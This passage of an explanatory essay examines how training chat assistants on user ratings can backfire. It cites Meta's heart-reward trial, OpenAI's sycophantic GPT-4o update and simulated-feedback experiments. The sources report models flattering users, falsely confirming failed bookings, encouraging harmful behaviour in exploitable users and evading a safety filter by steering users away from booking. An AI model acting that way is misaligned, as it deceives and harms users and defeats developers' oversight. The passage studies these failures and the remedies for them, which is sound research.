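A pleasant ending can also raise the final rating without improving the rest of the chat. Suppose a warm farewell adds 0.3 points to every chat's rating, while fixing the assistant's trouble with dates adds 2 points to one chat in ten. The farewell raises the average rating by 0.3 and the fix raises it by 0.2, so training favours the farewell.

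Meta ran into a version of this problem with real users, even though its reward came from single replies. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the hearts that people can add to replies from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about 0.1% of replies get one, and users often add it to the message that closes a conversation. The researchers trained a reward model on a million replies, each with up to ten earlier turns, to predict which would get a heart. They then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on predicted hearts. Users were randomly assigned to one of the three versions.

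| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have a heart. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to users who had not asked to leave. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version that wasn't, as we would expect from the guess-or-question example. According to the paper's introduction, the gain in hearts came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but that is hard to reconcile with a 16% fall in the helpfulness score. The gain is also small in absolute terms, from about 100 hearts per 100,000 replies to 128.

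### Interaction Quality as a reward

Researchers had already tried satisfaction as a reward for telephone systems. The usual reward there was task success, on the assumption that callers who get what they want are satisfied. Ultes, Miehle and Minker, in *On the Applicability of a User Satisfaction-based Reward for Dialogue Policy Learning*, replaced it with an estimate of Interaction Quality, the cumulative score that experts give a call after each exchange. They compared two rewards:

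R_success = 20 × S − T

R_quality = 20 × Q − T

T is the number of turns. S is 1 if the system completed the task and 0 otherwise, and Q is 1 if the estimated Interaction Quality at the end of the call is at least 4 and 0 otherwise. A 12-turn call that ends with an estimated Interaction Quality of 4 earns 20 − 12 = 8, while one that ends with a 3 earns −12. Subtracting T favours short calls, whereas adding up positive turn ratings favours long ones. Interaction Quality is cumulative, so its final value works as a dialogue rating.

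The system gave bus information and had to learn a policy, meaning when to ask for a detail such as the departure stop and when to confirm one. It practised on a simulated caller for 1,000 dialogues, and the researchers repeated the training five times with each reward. These are the averages over the last 200 dialogues:

| Reward | Task success | Turns | Estimated Interaction Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
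| Task success | 45.4% (±9.5) | 14.2 | 1.5 (±0.5) |
| Interaction Quality | 56.3% (±11.8) | 13.3 | 2.0 (±0.5) |

Ultes and colleagues concluded that Interaction Quality is a workable reward because it led to similar task success and higher estimated satisfaction. The difference in success was not statistically significant, and the ranges for Interaction Quality overlap. The same program estimated Interaction Quality for both the reward and the final comparison, so a policy that learned to raise the estimate without satisfying callers would also have scored well. Both Interaction Quality averages are at the dissatisfied end of the 1-to-5 scale. The experiment is modest evidence that a satisfaction reward need not reduce task success, at least for one task with simulated callers.

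### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, is the best-known failure of a thumbs-based reward in a product. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a sycophantic model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it had decided that the model was not behaving as intended, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version.

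According to the company, the update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an added reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Results on standard tests before the release were generally good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy. The company released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

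The company's explanation of the cause is an inference, which it labels an "early assessment". It believes that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. The company could have tested this by training a version with every change except the thumbs reward, but neither of its accounts reports such a comparison. The thumbs reward is a plausible contributor, but how much it contributed is unknown.

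Reward changes that look harmless separately could together teach a model to flatter. Suppose the main reward gives a candid reply 0.6 and a flattering one 0.5, while a reward based on predicted thumbs-up ratings gives them 0.6 and 0.9. If the main reward has a weight of 1 and the thumbs reward has a weight of w, the flattering reply scores higher when 0.5 + 0.9w is greater than 0.6 + 0.6w, which happens when w is above one third. At a weight of 0.2, the candid reply still scores higher. Adding a second reward with the same scores and weight brings the total to 0.4, and the model learns to flatter.

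An earlier account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would revise its methods to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". It doesn't say how the company would measure long-term satisfaction, or over what period.

### Experiments with simulated thumbs

Months before that update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained small models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone to see what they would learn (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). Language models played the users and rated the replies. In each round, the researchers made highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely, then collected new conversations with the updated model.

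In one setting, a user asks the assistant to book something, such as a flight. The booking tool fails, but the user can't see that. Users tended to give bad ratings to an assistant that admitted the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, and a user could give it a 5 without having a ticket. The assistant also learned to talk users out of the trip or to carry on as if nothing had happened.

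In another setting, users told the assistant about temptations such as drug use. Some of them, whom the researchers call "gameable", gave good ratings to replies that encouraged the harmful behaviour. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the assistant learned to recognise them from what they said about themselves and encouraged the behaviour, while it gave the other 98% appropriate advice. This pattern would not show up in an average rating, and it hardly showed up on standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity.

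The researchers chose these settings because they expected problems, and the simulated users rated responses as instructed. The experiments therefore show what training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can produce, but not how often it does. Meta's later experiment with real users led to cheerfulness and needless goodbyes, with no reported lies, but it kept separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. Han and colleagues did find a related bias in their reward model, which gave justified refusals lower scores because people rarely react to them with a heart. Filtering the training data barely helped. Similarly, Liu and colleagues found that some users in public chat logs praised models for complying with requests the models should have refused.

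### Thumbs and regret in Claude conversations

*Who's in Charge?* examines 1.5 million ordinary conversations for three ways in which Claude might disempower a user: by distorting the user's beliefs about reality, by replacing the user's value judgements with its own, or by taking over personal actions, such as writing a whole message to an ex-partner. A language model rated each conversation's potential for these harms. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

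The researchers applied the same ratings to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms received a higher share of thumbs up than average. The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened.

| Sign in the conversation | Share of thumbs up |
|---|---|
| The user adopts a false belief | Above average |
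| The user makes a value judgement that isn't really their own | Well below average |
| The user acts against their own values | Well below average |

According to Anthropic's summary of the research, users tend to like these exchanges in the moment but rate them poorly once they appear to have acted on them. The study compares different conversations, and no user rated the same one before and after acting, so it doesn't show that people change their minds. The low ratings also result partly from the method, because one of the main signs that a user had acted against their values was an expression of regret, such as "I should have listened to my own intuition", and people who write this are unlikely to click thumbs-up.

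The regret also had to appear in the same conversation, so someone who sent the message, lost a friend over it and never came back to the chat would not count. As *Who's in Charge?* points out, this probably makes its count of actual harm too low. It also means the study has no measure of regret a week or a month later.

The study tested separately whether a reward model used in training would favour such replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each of 360 invented prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, and a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness picked the best. Picking from more replies did not change the share of disempowering ones much. The reward model therefore seems less biased towards them than raw thumbs ratings are, but it does little to prevent them. The classifier used to label the replies was noisy, which could have hidden a modest effect.

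### What a dialogue rating would have caught

A failure can lower a dialogue rating only if the user discovers it before giving the rating. For each case above, the table shows whether the failure would probably lower each rating.

| Failure | Rating of the reply | Rating at the end of the chat | Rating some weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| A guess that needs correcting | No | Yes | Yes, if the user remembers it |
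| A needless goodbye | No | Only if the user wanted to go on | Probably not |
| Flattery | No | Probably not | Perhaps |
| A booking that does not exist | No | No | Yes |
| A message the user regrets sending | No | Only if the regret comes during the chat | Yes |
| A false belief that the user keeps | No | No | Probably not |

The evidence from the GPT-4o update supports the pessimistic entry for flattery. OpenAI says its trials with users measure side-by-side preferences and patterns of use as well as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the results for this update were still positive. A survey at the end of each chat would probably have missed the flattery too, because the same people would have answered it while they were still pleased.

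The Claude data suggest the same thing. The researchers treat each thumbs-up or thumbs-down as a rating of the whole conversation, so their results are closer to dialogue ratings than to ratings of single replies. Potentially disempowering conversations still received better ratings. Some users may have been rating only the last reply, but a user who has come to believe in a conspiracy has no more reason to complain about the whole conversation than about one message in it.

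So training on a dialogue rating would have corrected the guess and might have reduced the goodbyes, but it would still have led to most of the more serious failures. A developer who replaced misleading thumbs ratings with an end-of-chat survey would fix only the smaller part of the problem.

### Rewards that look several turns ahead

A developer can judge a reply by what follows it by simulating the rest of the conversation instead of waiting for a real user to finish it. Zhang and colleagues tested this on ambiguous factual questions, such as one about "football" that could refer to either of two sports. A model proposed a clarifying question, simulated users answered it according to what each had meant, and the model then gave its final answer. Clarifying questions that led to the right answers became the preferred examples in training. The table gives F-scores that compare the systems'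 answers with those the users wanted.

| Base model | Answers directly | Asks, trained on judgements of single replies | Asks, trained on the later answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 21.1 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 | 24.8 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma | 21.1 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

Judging a clarifying question by the exchange that follows it adds 4 to 6 points over judging the question by itself. Some of the larger gain over answering directly may come from hints in the simulated users' replies, since those users knew the right answer. The researchers removed replies that stated the answer, but Llama 2's score still rose from 25.4 to 38.3 on questions with only one reading, where there was nothing to clarify. These systems asked a question every time. A version of Llama 2 that could choose whether to ask did so in 56% of cases and scored 24.3, compared with 32.8 for the version that always asked.

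Wu and colleagues extended the idea to writing, programming and mathematics. For each possible reply, a language model plays the user for the next few turns, and the program scores the whole conversation so far:

Reward = task success − length penalty + engagement

The length penalty grows with the amount of text, up to a maximum of 1, and a language model rates engagement from 0 to 1. Looking two turns ahead gave a good balance between quality and computation. In simulations, the trained model outperformed one that was only told to ask questions, though its results were still modest. On difficult mathematics problems, for example, accuracy rose from 12.5% to 16.5%.

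Real users also preferred the new model. In a study where 201 people each wrote a document with an anonymous assistant, satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the new model than with the original, and the work took 10.4% less time. Participants rated the interaction every three turns and at the end. Ratings of the original model fell in the later turns, while those of the new model rose. This is the best evidence here that a reward covering several turns improves people's view of the whole dialogue, although the reward came from simulated users and a language model rather than from human ratings.

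The trained model sometimes asks too many clarifying questions. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16% for the original model. But it directly answered 72% of the clear ones, down from 90%, and some participants in the writing study complained that they had to repeat information.

Training a system to optimise for later ratings is not necessarily safer, either. In one setting that Williams and colleagues tested, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who went ahead had a good experience and rated the assistant's next reply more highly, so the assistant learned not to mention the risks. A reward that covers more turns gives a system more ways to influence the user who gives the ratings. The researchers also tried conversations of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harmful behaviour,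 but they attribute this to unstable training.

### Combining levels and delaying the rating

Combining the two levels lets the turn ratings locate faults while the dialogue rating steers training toward better dialogues. Suppose each reply earns the dialogue rating plus *a* times its own rating. The guess then earns 3 + 4*a* and the question earns 5 + 3*a*, so the question earns more as long as *a* is less than 2. In practice, the developer would have to find a safe value of *a* by trial.

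None of these experiments trained a system on people's ratings at both levels, so the evidence for combining them comes only from prediction studies. Gooding and Grefenstette propose using their predictor, which combines the text with the shape of the conversation, as a reward for training, but they tested it only on finished conversations. A system trained on it might learn to change the shape without improving the service. For instance, it could avoid the penalty for repetitive replies by wording each apology differently.

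Delayed ratings would discourage the false booking only if they carried enough weight. Suppose the booking tool fails. If the assistant lies, the traveller rates the chat 5 at the end and 1 after her journey. If it admits the error, she rates it 2 at the end and 3 later, when she has bought a ticket elsewhere. With a weight of w on the later rating and 1 − w on the earlier one, the lie scores 5 − 4w and the truth scores 2 + w, so the truth scores higher only if w is more than 0.6. If a few delayed surveys were added to a large supply of immediate ratings, the lie would still score higher.

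Retention, or whether people come back, is easier to record than how they feel later, but it is a poor substitute. Han and colleagues found that people whose share of replies with a heart was 10 percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. This correlation across users does not show that training a model to earn hearts brings people back. They also warn that long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to predict from individual replies. People may also return to an assistant because they depend on it. *Who's in Charge?* cites two randomised trials of sustained AI use, neither of which found clear long-term benefits for users' psychological or social health.

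### Checks that do not depend on approval

The railway can catch a false confirmation by checking it against the booking system, whatever the traveller thinks of the chat. Where such a record exists, this check is the most direct remedy, and the reward can include a large penalty for each confirmation without a booking.

Many failures have no such record, so developers use other models as judges. Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced the harm, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the assistant from lying about successful bookings, but the assistant learned to steer users away from booking instead, which the filter was worse at detecting. Mixing in ordinary safety training data did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up 75% of the data. But it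 improved the models' scores on safety benchmarks, so a developer who relied on those would have underestimated the problem.

Reducing the weight on approval also helps, but only partly. At the lower weight on hearts, Meta's model did not repeat its goodbyes and lost less helpfulness, but it still asked fewer follow-up questions. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is already high, so that charm would not make up for an unhelpful reply, but they left this for later work.

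After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when trials with users look good. This rule would have given the expert testers' doubts more weight in April 2025. But the rule depends on testers noticing the problem, and harm that builds up over many messages is harder to notice than a flattering reply. Anthropic says its safeguards work mainly on single exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time.

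Checks also need to cover whether users got what they came for. If the railway only compared confirmations with bookings, an assistant that talked customers out of travelling would pass, because it would confirm nothing. To detect this, the railway would also have to count the customers who asked for a ticket and left without one.
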